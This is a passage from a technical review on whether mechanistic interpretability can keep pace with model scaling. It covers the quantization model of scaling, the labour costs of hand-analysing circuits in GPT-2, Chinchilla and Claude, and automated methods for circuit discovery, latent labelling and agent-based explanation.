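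## Whether the number of mechanisms grows faster than capability

Nobody has directly measured how the number of mechanisms changes as networks become more capable. The most developed theory is in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which tries to explain why a language model's average loss falls smoothly as the model grows, even though some of its abilities appear suddenly.

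### The quantization model

Michaud and colleagues suppose that a network's knowledge and skills come in indivisible units, which they call quanta. One unit might retrieve a fact and another might carry out an algorithm. At any moment the network either has a unit or lacks it, and an efficiently trained network learns the most used units first. If k is a unit's rank in order of use, the probability that a randomly chosen prediction uses it is

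p(k) = k^−(1+α) ÷ ζ(1+α)

Here α is a positive number that sets how quickly use falls with rank, and ζ(1+α) is the sum of k^−(1+α) over all ranks k, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In the simplest version, every prediction uses exactly one unit. The loss on that prediction is b if the network lacks the unit and a if it has it. For a network that has learned the first n units, the share of predictions that need a missing one is

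T(n) = p(n+1) + p(n+2) + … ≈ n^−α ÷ (α × ζ(1+α))

where an integral replaces the sum. The average loss is a + (b − a) × T(n). More units can't reduce a, so the reducible loss is the second part, which falls as n^−α.

If α is 0.1, halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.1), or about 1,000, times as many units, so the number of mechanisms grows far faster than capability as measured by loss. But loss is an odd measure of capability, since a small fall in loss can reflect many new skills. If capability means the number of skills a network has, capability and the number of mechanisms grow together by definition. It is more useful to compare the number of units with the work that people or machines can put into explaining them.

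### How much a fixed effort would explain

The same formula describes coverage, because T(n) is the share of uses left unexplained when researchers explain the n most used units. The table applies it to a network that has learned everything on an unlimited list. The figures are theoretical and weren't measured in a real network, although 0.083 and 0.24 are rough estimates of α from language models.

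| α | Growth in units that halves the loss | Uses unexplained after 1,000 units | After 1 million units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.083 | about 4,200 times | 54% | 30% |
| 0.1 | about 1,000 times | 47% | 24% |
| 0.24 | about 18 times | 17% | 3% |
| 1 | 2 times | 0.06% | 0.00006% |

If α is 1, a thousand explanations would cover nearly everything the network does, but if α is 0.1, producing a thousand times as many explanations only halves the unexplained share.

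A real network has learned only part of the list. With α still at 0.1, explaining 1,000 units leaves 31% of uses unexplained in a network with a million units and 40% in a network with a billion. If the number of explained units stays fixed as networks grow, the explained share of uses falls slowly and never drops below 53%, while the explained share of units falls from 0.1% to 0.0001%. In this theory, every skill that only the larger network has is also unexplained, because each new unit is rarer than the old ones.

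These percentages depend on each prediction using a single unit, which is unlikely for real text. Suppose each prediction uses five units, chosen independently. Explaining the million most used units covers 76% of uses, but it would cover all five units for only about a quarter of predictions.

### How the cost grows with training compute

Michaud and colleagues assume that every unit takes up the same number of parameters, so the number of units n grows in proportion to the number of parameters N. Training compute C is roughly 6 × N × D, where D is the number of training tokens, according to Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. They also recount the influential 2022 recommendation by Hoffmann and colleagues that N and D should grow at comparable rates. Compute then grows as N², which gives

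cost of labelling every unit ∝ n ∝ C^½

cost of checking every pair of units ∝ n² ∝ C

A network trained with 100 times the compute would have ten times as many units and 100 times as many pairs. If a machine can label each unit with a fixed amount of compute, labelling them all takes a shrinking share of the compute used for training. Labelling by hand gets harder, because people's working hours don't grow with compute. Checking every pair by machine takes a constant share, and checking every group of three would take a growing share. In practice, researchers could skip most pairs, since two very rare units are hardly ever active on the same text.

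Finding the units may take more compute than labelling them. The compute needed to train a dictionary grows as the number of latents times the number of training tokens. For the rarest of n units to appear a fixed number of times, the number of tokens must grow as n^(1+α). If each unit needs its own latent, the dictionary's training compute therefore grows as n^(2+α). With α = 0.1, it grows as C^1.05, slightly faster than C, the compute used to train the network.

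All of this is sensitive to the assumption that units are equally large. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, let the k-th unit take up k^δ parameters, in which case

n ∝ N^(1/(1+δ))

and the loss falls with parameters as N^(−α/(1+δ)). If rarer skills are more complicated and δ is 1, the number of units grows only as the fourth root of compute. The observed slope of the loss curve would then also imply an α twice as large, and so a lighter tail. But δ could be negative if new skills reuse parts of old ones and need few parameters of their own. At δ = −0.5, the number of units grows as fast as compute, and the number of pairs grows as its square. Reuse would make each new unit easier to explain, but it would also let the network hold more of them.

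### Evidence from toy tasks and language models

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on data built to fit it. Each input had 500 bits that specified which of 500 tasks to do, followed by 100 bits of data. The answer was whether three particular data bits, different for each task, contained an odd number of ones. Task frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. Small networks learned the tasks suddenly and roughly in order of frequency, while their average loss fell smoothly, close to the predicted power law. This shows that the theory can work, given suitable data.

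The theory is much harder to test on natural text. In the Pythia family of language models, loss fell with size as a power law with an exponent of 0.083 across the six smallest models tested, which start at 19 million parameters. The seventh, with 6.4 billion parameters, didn't fit the trend. If the theory is right, the frequencies of skills should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.083.

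To look for the skills themselves, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and confidently. For each token, they computed the gradient, which describes how changing each weight would affect the loss. Two predictions that depend on the same unit should have similar gradients, so the researchers grouped the tokens by gradient similarity. Many groups made sense, such as one made up of numbers that continued a sequence. In most groups, the predictions were all of the same token, although usually for a coherent reason.

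Group sizes fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and describe the two values as compatible. But as the table shows, explaining a million units would leave 3% of uses unexplained at a slope of −1.24 and 30% at −1.08. The measurement is therefore too imprecise to tell whether a large project could cover most of what a model does.

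Xu and colleagues later tested the theory's predictions about how model size and data interact. The standard formula, named after the Chinchilla model, adds one term for size and another for data, so extra data should help small and large models equally. In the quantization model, whichever is scarcer limits how many units a network learns. They trained models of five sizes, up to 1.4 billion parameters, on four amounts of text, up to 400 million tokens, with many passes through the data. Extra data helped the large models more. A formula based on quanta had a typical error of 0.013 in the loss, about half that of the Chinchilla formula, with one fewer adjustable number. A version with a softer transition between the two limits had an error of 0.008. Fitting that version gives an α of about 0.14, between the two earlier estimates.

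This supports the idea that size and data jointly limit what a network learns, but it provides little evidence about whether the network learns it in discrete units. The formula uses only the total number of skills, and Xu and colleagues mention another theory that leads to the same scaling behaviour. Their models were also tiny by current standards.

The theory predicts the effect of model size accurately but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with more training steps, according to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), a paper from some of the same researchers. The paper proposes two alternatives, the Domino and Geometry models, but does not claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling either.

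### Smooth loss and sudden skills

If units are all-or-nothing, the loss on a single token should drop suddenly at some model size. Michaud and colleagues found tokens like this in the Pythia models, but more often the loss improved at several sizes. They suggest that these tokens depend on many units, just as a person's height depends on many genes. This explanation makes the theory fit the results but also makes it hard to refute, since a sum of enough small steps can look like any smooth curve. They acknowledge that it might be simpler to treat learning as gradual, and that some of the sudden drops could be noise, because they had only one training run at each size.

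*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that gradually learned useful internal features while their performance stayed poor, then abruptly mastered the whole task. Someone counting skills by drops in the loss would record only one event, even though several mechanisms had formed over a long period.

The idea that networks learn skills in a common order has better support. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters through up to a trillion tokens of training. They tested each model on 91 simple tasks, such as copying a word, naming a country's capital or putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. Models from different families reached a fixed accuracy on these tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Copying came first,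 and multistep arithmetic was among the last. The agreement didn't hold when the researchers instead measured when each model reached a given fraction of its own best score.

A common order could help researchers carry explanations over from small models to large ones, although two models can acquire the same skill at the same stage and still implement it differently. The study also found that combined tasks usually emerged after their parts, which casts doubt on the quantization model's simplifying assumption that skills are independent. Liu and colleagues criticise the model for this assumption, and Michaud and colleagues had already suggested that a hierarchy of dependencies might be more realistic.

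### General mechanisms in place of special ones

In the quantization model, a network only adds units as it grows. A real network can also replace many units with one, as the small transformer trained on modular addition did when it switched from memorised answers to an algorithm. If larger language models often do this, they could gain capability while the number of mechanisms behind a given skill falls. Michaud and colleagues allow that scaling may change what networks learn instead of just adding to it.

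Minniti and colleagues show that the mix of problems in the training data can affect whether a network reuses what it has learned or learns a separate shortcut for each problem. They trained networks on simple logical problems and on compound problems that used the simple ones as parts. When the compound problems were only 1.1 times as common as the simple ones, the networks learned the simple ones first, as expected if they were building on those solutions. When the same compound problems were five times as common, the networks learned most of them before the simple ones, and the loss curves were more consistent with separate shortcuts than with reuse. The researchers inferred the shortcuts from the order of learning and the shape of the loss curves, without examining the circuits.

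They explain this with a simple ratio. The time a network takes to learn a unit is roughly

difficulty of the unit, given what the network already has ÷ share of examples that need it

A model that has learned the parts of a task can learn the whole more easily, but if the whole is common enough, it may be worth learning directly. Some combinations are very common in natural text and others hardly ever occur, so a language model probably contains both shortcuts and general mechanisms. This would fit the mixture researchers have found in how models do arithmetic.

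General mechanisms can't replace the arbitrary facts in the tail, such as the locations of Olah's coffee shops. But a network may store millions of such facts in a similar format and retrieve them all in the same way, so a researcher could understand the retrieval without examining every fact. Michaud and colleagues would count each fact as a unit, whereas a researcher counting reusable pieces of computation might count one mechanism that retrieves them all. If facts make up most of the tail, the number of mechanisms could grow much more slowly than the number of units.

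How much this helps depends on how uniform the retrieval is. The arithmetic results are discouraging, since even a skill with a simple exact rule involved thousands of neurons implementing many kinds of heuristic. If each skill consists of hundreds of such parts, explaining it takes hundreds of times more work at every model size. The growth rate changes only if the number of parts per skill also changes with model size, and nobody has established that it does.

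### Circuit size in larger models

Even if larger networks have more mechanisms, each one might be easier or harder to isolate than in a smaller network. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, tested the common assumption that circuits spread out as models grow. The study compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models on three tasks: naming the recipient in a sentence about two people, continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens, and recalling facts. Venkatesh removed attention heads one by one, starting with the most important, until the model lost 80% of its performance on the task.

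| Task | Heads removed, Pythia 160M / 1.4B / 6.9B | Heads removed, Qwen2.5 0.5B / 1.5B / 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient | 5 / 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Repeated sequence | no working circuit / 22 / 28 | 2 / 6 / 6 |
| Facts that all three models knew | 135 / 50 / 93 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Facts that each model knew | 135 / 36 / 4 | 1 / 1 / 1 |

The results differ far more between model families than between model sizes. Within Pythia, the number of heads rose slightly with size on the repeated sequences and fell sharply on the facts each model could recall. Venkatesh attributes the difference between families to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the vectors that determine where they can attend and what they move, whereas each head in Pythia has its own. Most current large models share these vectors in some way to save memory, so they may be easier to study than their size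 suggests.

The results count against a simple rule that circuits spread out with scale. They are weaker evidence that any of these circuits is easy to understand. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both facts and names was in the first attention layer, which suggests that it does something the model needs for many purposes. Removing such a head would disrupt many abilities without showing how any of them works. As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer, which did no damage, but this doesn't rule out that possibility. A better control would remove the critical head and test the model on unrelated tasks.

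There are other reasons for caution. Removing one shared set of vectors in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model disables seven heads, so counts from the two families may not be comparable. The experiment didn't remove MLPs, where earlier research had located much of a model's factual knowledge. The paper also gives conflicting head counts, one and eight, for the smallest Qwen model on the factual task. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families differ in training data and methods as well as in attention. To isolate the effect of the architecture, someone would have to train matched models with and without sharing.

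A study of three known circuits can't show how many circuits a model has. Even if each circuit is compact, there could be too many to examine.

### Capability from longer reasoning and tools

Some gains in capability need no new mechanisms. When a model spends longer on a problem, it runs the same weights more times, so it uses mechanisms it already had. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) models reasoning as a search through skills the model acquired in training. In a small example, some of the models trained by Deng and colleagues multiplied numbers by writing out a series of easy steps.

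Tools can move a computation out of the network. A model that writes a short program to multiply two numbers doesn't need its own multiplication heuristics, and a person can read the program. The network still has to determine when to use the tool and what input to give it, but that may take fewer mechanisms than the skills the tool replaces.

If much of the recent progress comes from these sources, capability could plausibly grow faster than the number of mechanisms. But developers usually train models to reason at length and use tools, and this training changes the weights. It may add new mechanisms, or it may mostly adjust when the model uses existing ones. Counting mechanisms before and after training could show which. Developers also continue to train larger networks on more data, which should add more mechanisms.

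Reuse also means that an explanation has to cover how mechanisms combine. Twenty familiar mechanisms can combine over thousands of steps to produce a plan that none of them contains, and someone who understands each step may still not foresee the plan. How often a mechanism is active also depends on the text. One that is active once in ten million tokens of web text might be active on every page of a long mathematical argument, so coverage measured on ordinary text could be a poor guide to coverage when the model is reasoning.

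### Why nobody has counted mechanisms

Counting mechanisms is difficult because it requires deciding what counts as one. For example, Minniti and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer to turn numerals into English words, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six". They split its learning history into units, adding one at a time until the next would explain less than a chosen share of what they wanted to explain. A 3% threshold gave 13 units, and a finer split gave 22. They also wrote an ordinary program for the same task with 20 subroutines, but another programmer could easily have used 10 or 30.

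Nothing in the network singles out one of these numbers as correct. The 13-unit version was useful, since a simplified model built from it predicted the same next word as the transformer about 85% of the time, but that doesn't make its level of detail the correct one. Minniti and colleagues haven't yet applied the method to language models, and they say researchers would first need to check whether different training runs yield the same units.

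In language models, the number of mechanisms found can depend on the tool, as when wider dictionaries split their latents. Parameter decomposition gave a steadier count, but it left out very rare components, and in the quantization model most units are very rare. Theoretical limits don't settle the matter either. Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that researchers call a network's capacity, and note that for some families of tasks, a network needs more width to compute a set of results than to store them. So the number of features that fit in a layer is not the number of mechanisms the network can run.

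A useful count would need a rule for when two predictions use the same mechanism, preferably one based on interventions. For example, researchers could require that disabling the mechanism harms both predictions in the way its description implies and leaves other predictions unchanged. They would have to apply the same rule, at the same level of detail, to models of several sizes with the same architecture and training data. Repeated training runs would show how much of any difference was due to chance. The number of mechanisms would still depend on the rule, but the growth rate might not, and it determines whether analysis can keep up.

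Researchers could estimate the tail without finding every mechanism. Ecologists often use a method devised by I. J. Good and Alan Turing to estimate what share of all individuals belong to species they haven't yet caught. They divide the number of species that appear exactly once in a sample by the sample size. Researchers could do the same with a million randomly chosen uses of mechanisms. In the quantization model, with an unlimited list of units, about 32% of uses would belong to unseen units if α were 0.1, and about 8% if it were 0.24. With a sample of that size, researchers could distinguish between values of α that current measurements can't separate, if they could reliably tell whether two uses involved the same mechanism.

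## The labour of explaining one behaviour by hand

To estimate the total work from a count of mechanisms, we need to know how long one explanation takes. Researchers rarely publish their hours, but they do describe what they did. They first have to choose a behaviour and write suitable prompts. Then they break the network into parts, describe the parts, test the descriptions, and work out what the explanation leaves out.

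### Twenty-six attention heads for one kind of sentence

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) explains how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 144 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule gives the right answer: find all the names, drop the one that appears twice, and output the other.

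The researchers wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. For comparison, they also filled the same templates with three unrelated names, which leaves no right answer. Replacing a head's activity with its average on these comparison sentences removes information about which name is repeated but keeps information about grammar. They had first tried setting a head's activity to zero, which gave noisy results.

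They then worked backwards from the output. For each head, they swapped in its direct contribution from a three-name sentence and measured how far the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell. The fall was largest for three heads in the later layers. These heads attended mostly to "Mary" and seemed to copy it, so the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended entirely to some other name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Next they looked for the heads that influenced those three, and so on back towards the input. At each stage, a person had to look at the attention patterns, guess what the heads did and design a test of the guess.

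The circuit the researchers found has 26 heads in seven groups. Some detect the repeated name, others steer the copying heads away from it, and two lower the model's preference for the right name, for reasons the researchers could only guess. Eight are backups that take over when the copying heads are removed. The researchers found them when they removed all three copying heads and the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%.

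In the full model, the logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than the logit for the wrong one. The circuit alone came within 0.46 of this. But when the researchers searched for sets of heads to remove from both the circuit and the full model, they found some that left the two as much as 3.09 apart, so the circuit was missing something important. They didn't analyse the MLPs, although the model couldn't do the task without the ones after the first layer. They also skipped some checks for lack of time. The paper's five authors didn't publish how many hours they spent.

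### Months of work on Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried similar methods on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They studied only how the model outputs the right letter for a multiple-choice question once it has identified the correct answer, and not how it identifies that answer. They also worded the prompt carefully, ending it with an opening bracket so that the model wouldn't divide its prediction among several nearly identical tokens.

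The methods worked on the larger model. The researchers found 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLPs) that together produced 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter. They sorted the heads into four groups by their attention patterns, though the boundaries were not sharp. They spent much of the remaining effort on the group that attends to the correct letter and copies it.

They hypothesised that these heads pick out "the nth item in a list". To test this, they built a simplified version of the heads that kept only three dimensions of the vectors that determine where each head attends. It worked as well as the original when the options were labelled A to D, but recovered only a third to half of the loss when the labels were random capital letters. The heads therefore seem to use the particular letter as well as the item's place in the list. They did not find most of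 the circuit that feeds these heads.

Lieberum did most of the experiments, and some of the other six authors mainly gave advice. Neel Nanda, in a post also titled *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, called finding the circuits "a many month manual slog" and said the infrastructure had been a major difficulty too. The team didn't publish the total person-hours.

### A few hours for one prompt

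In circuit tracing, software builds the graph, and much of the human work is reading it. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers said that understanding the circuits they saw took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. That estimate presumably excludes the time spent developing the method and training the transcoder.

Explaining one behaviour by hand takes hours because even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. To label a latent, a person looks at texts that activate it, the tokens it promotes and the other latents it connects to. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from machine-written labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

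People also mislabel latents. In arithmetic, the researchers could check their labels by plotting a latent's activity on every sum of two numbers below 100. From text examples alone, they had thought that one latent represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Nobody can make an equivalent plot for latents related to refusal, so similar mistakes there would be harder to notice.

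Researchers then group the latents. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic clustering methods, but none produced all the groups they needed, so they grouped the latents by hand. Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so that they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results.

The published information on labour is sparse:

| Behaviour | Authors | Published time |
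|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient, GPT-2 small | 5 | None |
| Choosing the right letter, Chinchilla | 7 | "Many" months for the project |
| Answering one prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27 | A few hours per prompt |

The 27 authors developed the method and carried out all the case studies, so 27 is not the number of people who worked on a single prompt.

### Why separate explanations don't add up to a whole

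An attribution graph covers only one prompt. To find a general method, researchers have to compare many graphs, and manual grouping makes that difficult.

Ameisen and colleagues examined twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". No single latent was active on all twelve, and latents from larger transcoders tended to be active on even fewer. A group of latents that a person labels "say *during*" in one prompt's graph may therefore need rebuilding for the next. Ameisen and colleagues describe the grouping as labour-intensive and say it probably loses information.

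Labels chosen for one prompt don't always fit another either. One of the latents in the "Texas" group for the question about Dallas responds to law and government in Texas. The legal part doesn't matter when the model is naming the state capital, but it might in a question about Texan courts. Another latent, in a group for Michael Jordan, responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. Including it was reasonable for that prompt, but the label would be misleading almost anywhere else.

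Attention heads have the same problem. Researchers already knew that induction heads help a model continue a repeated sequence. Wang and colleagues found that the induction heads in their circuit instead signalled that a name had appeared before and where, so someone who relied on the existing description would have got their role wrong.

Explanations also have gaps. Wang and colleagues used their account to design sentences that should cause the model to make mistakes, by mentioning Mary a second time before John gives her the drink. As predicted, the model made more mistakes, giving the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. But they couldn't fully explain what happened inside the model on these sentences.

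*GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* (2024) tested the model on all 9 million sentences that one type of the original templates could produce, and the model failed on a significant share of the names, including Lisa. The original study had found that the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, but a model can reach an average that high and still usually fail on a few names. In May 2026, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) examined the model's mistakes on a set of prompts where it was right 79.7% of the time. Researchers have been studying this one sentence pattern in a very small model for more than three years.

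### What labelling everything would cost

As an illustration, suppose that people set out to label every latent in a transcoder with 10 million latents, the size of the largest one for the 18-layer model, and that each label takes ten minutes:

10,000,000 latents × 10 minutes ≈ 1.67 million hours

1.67 million hours ÷ 2,000 working hours a year ≈ 830 person-years

A team of 27 would need about 31 years. The 30 million latents for Claude 3.5 Haiku would take 2,500 person-years. Ten minutes per latent is an assumption, but even at one minute, the smaller job would take 83 person-years.

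This work would produce only a list of labels. Examining the latents' connections would take another 830 person-years, assuming each of the 10 million latents had just ten connections worth examining and each connection took one minute. People could save time by labelling similar latents together, but they still wouldn't have explained the reconstruction error or the attention patterns.

Working prompt by prompt is also laborious. At three hours per graph, one person could read about 670 graphs a year. But each graph explains only one output token, and a reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers. Reading a separate graph for each of 5,000 tokens would take one person about seven and a half years. Neighbouring tokens probably share much of their computation, so the real figure should be lower, but still too high for routine use.

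### Whether new cases are getting cheaper

It may not be necessary to explain everything a model does. In a joint review of circuit research, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare interpretability to biology, where people make predictions and develop medicines without a complete account of any organism. They argue that existing tools, though imperfect, can already answer many important questions. This seems right when someone already knows which behaviour they want to understand. A developer who wants to know why a model keeps making a particular mistake may need a few dozen graphs rather than 830 person-years of labels. This approach is less helpful for finding a behaviour that nobody has noticed, because there is no prompt to start from.

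Shared tools also reduce the work each person has to do. Once someone has trained a transcoder, other people can use it for any number of prompts. Several groups have reimplemented circuit tracing, and there is an open-source library for models such as Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Neuronpedia, a public website, lets people make graphs without setting up their own hardware. In another section of the joint review, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that Neuronpedia's users had generated more than 7,000 graphs. The count shows that graphs have become easy to make, but it doesn't measure how many anyone has understood. Reading them all at three hours each would take about ten person-years.

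Some evidence suggests that old explanations make new ones easier to find. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that the overall algorithm for the indirect-object task stays the same across training and model size, even when the individual heads change. A researcher studying a new model can therefore start with a good guess about the algorithm, but still has to find the heads and check them. The guess may also be incomplete. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads that directly affected the answer didn't attend to either name.

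Newer tools may also reduce the work of explaining a single behaviour. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* uses a cross-layer transcoder to re-examine how GPT-2 judges whether one number is greater than another, which an earlier team had explained in 2023. The paper reports that the transcoder found interesting structure "semi-autonomously", which suggests less manual searching. But its results also hint that sparse models of this kind may differ in how they represent and break down a mechanism, so a person may still have to compare their explanations.

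Some of the fall from many months for Chinchilla to a few hours for a prompt in Haiku is surely progress. Programs now do much of the search for components, which *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* calls "arduous" when people do it. But the two figures cover different work. The Chinchilla team spent its months getting the tools to work on a much larger model and testing an explanation on many questions and several kinds of label. The few hours at Anthropic are for understanding one prompt, after other people have built the tools.

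Repeating a famous case with AI assistance doesn't settle the matter either, because the AI may just be remembering the published answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) documents that GPT-5 can describe the main groups of heads in the circuit from *Interpretability in the Wild* and cite the paper, although it credited the work to Anthropic when most of the authors were at Redwood Research. A better test would be to give researchers a behaviour that nobody has explained, let some use the new tools and others only the old ones, and record how many hours each group takes to produce an explanation that correctly predicts the model's answers to new prompts.

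## How much of the analysis can be automated

Most of the manual work of analyzing a circuit goes into finding the components that matter, describing what each one does, and testing whether the description is right. Software now does much of the searching. Language models can write millions of descriptions, and researchers now let them run experiments on their own, with mixed results.

### Finding the components

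Wang and colleagues chose each swap of activations themselves when they looked for the heads behind the indirect-object task. In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search with a method called ACDC. For each connection between two components, the program replaces the signal it carries with the signal from a different prompt, and deletes the connection if the output hardly changes. The remaining connections form the circuit. Every test needs another run of the model, so the search is slow on a model like Llama-3.1-8B, which has about a million connections.

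Edge attribution patching, which Aaquib Syed and colleagues developed, estimates all the effects together. The program calculates a gradient for each connection, meaning how fast the output changes as that signal changes, and then approximates

effect of the swap ≈ (signal on the other prompt − original signal) × gradient

This takes only a few passes through the model for each pair of prompts, however many connections there are. But it treats the output as a linear function of the signal. Suppose a signal raises a logit by its own value, up to a maximum of 1, and the swap reduces the signal from 3 to 0. The logit falls by 1, but the estimated fall is zero, because small changes in the signal have no effect at 3 and the gradient there is therefore zero. A 2024 refinement by Michael Hanna and colleagues averages the gradient over points between the two values. In this example, the gradient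 is 1 for a third of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying that by the change of 3 gives the correct fall of 1.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, do without swaps altogether. Their method, CircuitLasso, records activations on many inputs and fits a linear regression that predicts each component from earlier ones, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. The remaining coefficients are the connections. They tested it on 16 small transformers from InterpBench, a benchmark whose creators trained each model to carry out a known program, and on the indirect-object task:

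| Method | Average wrong or missing connections | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 3.61 | 33.7 seconds |
| With averaged gradients | 2.98 | 49.1 seconds |
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 seconds |

CircuitLasso is about as accurate as the best competing method and three times as fast. About 81% of its errors were missed connections. However, it uses regression, which can link components that vary together even when neither influences the other. In GPT-2 small, it connected a latent for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues attribute this connection to a coincidence in the data.

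Speed matters more with latents, because a large dictionary has far too many pairs to test individually. In an experiment to stop a classifier from using gender to predict people's professions, CircuitLasso selected latents from Gemma 2 9B in 107 seconds, compared with 908 seconds for a method based on interventions. People still had to read the latents to see which ones concerned gender, and neither time includes that work.

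### Whether one task has one circuit

These methods usually average over many prompts and return a single circuit, which makes sense only if the model handles all the prompts the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested a case where it doesn't. They mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. On their scale, a circuit that scores 1 matches the full model, and one that scores 0 is no better than having no circuit.

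| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, mixed equally | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit scores at least as well as the separate ones, although it combines two mechanisms that can't substitute for each other. A high score is therefore not evidence that a circuit is a single mechanism.

The same problem can arise within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks that differed in wording, difficulty or subject matter, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one circuit did, and in 7, neither did. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

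The variants seem to use overlapping sets of parts, so this result doesn't mean that two-thirds of the pairs use separate mechanisms. When only one circuit in a pair transfers, it may contain the other. Even in the seven pairs where neither transferred, the circuits shared a median of 45% of their combined connections, compared with 54% in pairs where both did. This overlap fits the earlier evidence of many heuristics in arithmetic.

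Rai and colleagues' remedy is to group prompts with similar connection scores before the search. For the seven clearest pairs, this mostly separated the two variants, although the researchers had told the program how many groups to make. For the other pairs, it wasn't consistently better than grouping the prompts at random. Programs can quickly find a circuit for a set of prompts, but they can't yet reliably determine how many circuits the set requires.

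### Writing the labels

In the standard method of automated labelling, one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict the latent's activity. The method dates from 2023, when researchers at OpenAI applied it to neurons. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the first model works from texts that strongly activate the latent, and the label's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity on new text.

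This score depends heavily on which new texts are used. For example, researchers first took one latent to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Suppose that half of the test texts activate this latent and the other half are web pages without any arithmetic. If the latent is simply on or off, the wrong label gets a perfect score. If the test instead has one sum for each of the 100 ordered pairs of final digits, the latent is active on two sums, while the label predicts activity on ten, and the correlation falls to 0.43. The second test reveals the mistake only because its designer thought of trying other sums.

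An accurate account of when a latent is active may not explain what it does. In a May 2026 note from Anthropic, Goel, Kauvar and Turner asked a model for the colour of grass and found two latents that both responded to "green" and promoted green-related words. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second latent fed latents for numerical colour codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing the second latent changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

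They then made ten groups of three to five look-alike latents, only one of which changed the model's answer when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group from most to least likely to have this effect. The error is 0 if Claude always ranks the right latent first, 1 if it always ranks it last, and 0.5 on average if it guesses.

| What Claude saw for each latent | Rank error |
|---|---|
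| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the output tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later latents it affects | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, an error of 0.355 corresponds to an average rank of 2.4 for the right latent, compared with 3 for guessing. The downstream connections helped, but much of the problem remains. Ten groups is a small sample, and the researchers chose unusually similar latents, so typical ones should be easier to identify. Still, many labels are based only on activating texts and promoted tokens, which here did hardly better than guessing.

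Reading the labels is also a lot of work. According to a June 2026 note from Anthropic, even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of latent activations. The note describes dictionaries that reconstruct the average activation over a whole turn. If 100 latents are active at a time, a reader has 100 activations to interpret for a 1,000-token turn instead of 100,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the shorter list as a complete description of the turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick out the turn from ten candidates, it was right 74% of the time with the shorter list and 95% with the longer one.

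Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trains a model to turn activations directly into text, so the reader doesn't have to interpret a list of latents. Someone still has to check whether the text is true, though.

### Agents that explain circuits

An agent here is a language model that can run code and use the results to choose its next step. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent called HyVE. HyVE studies a component's activity, proposes a role for the component, writes an experiment to test the proposal, and revises the proposal if the experiment contradicts it. The researchers gave HyVE 84 circuits with known answers, containing 163 components.

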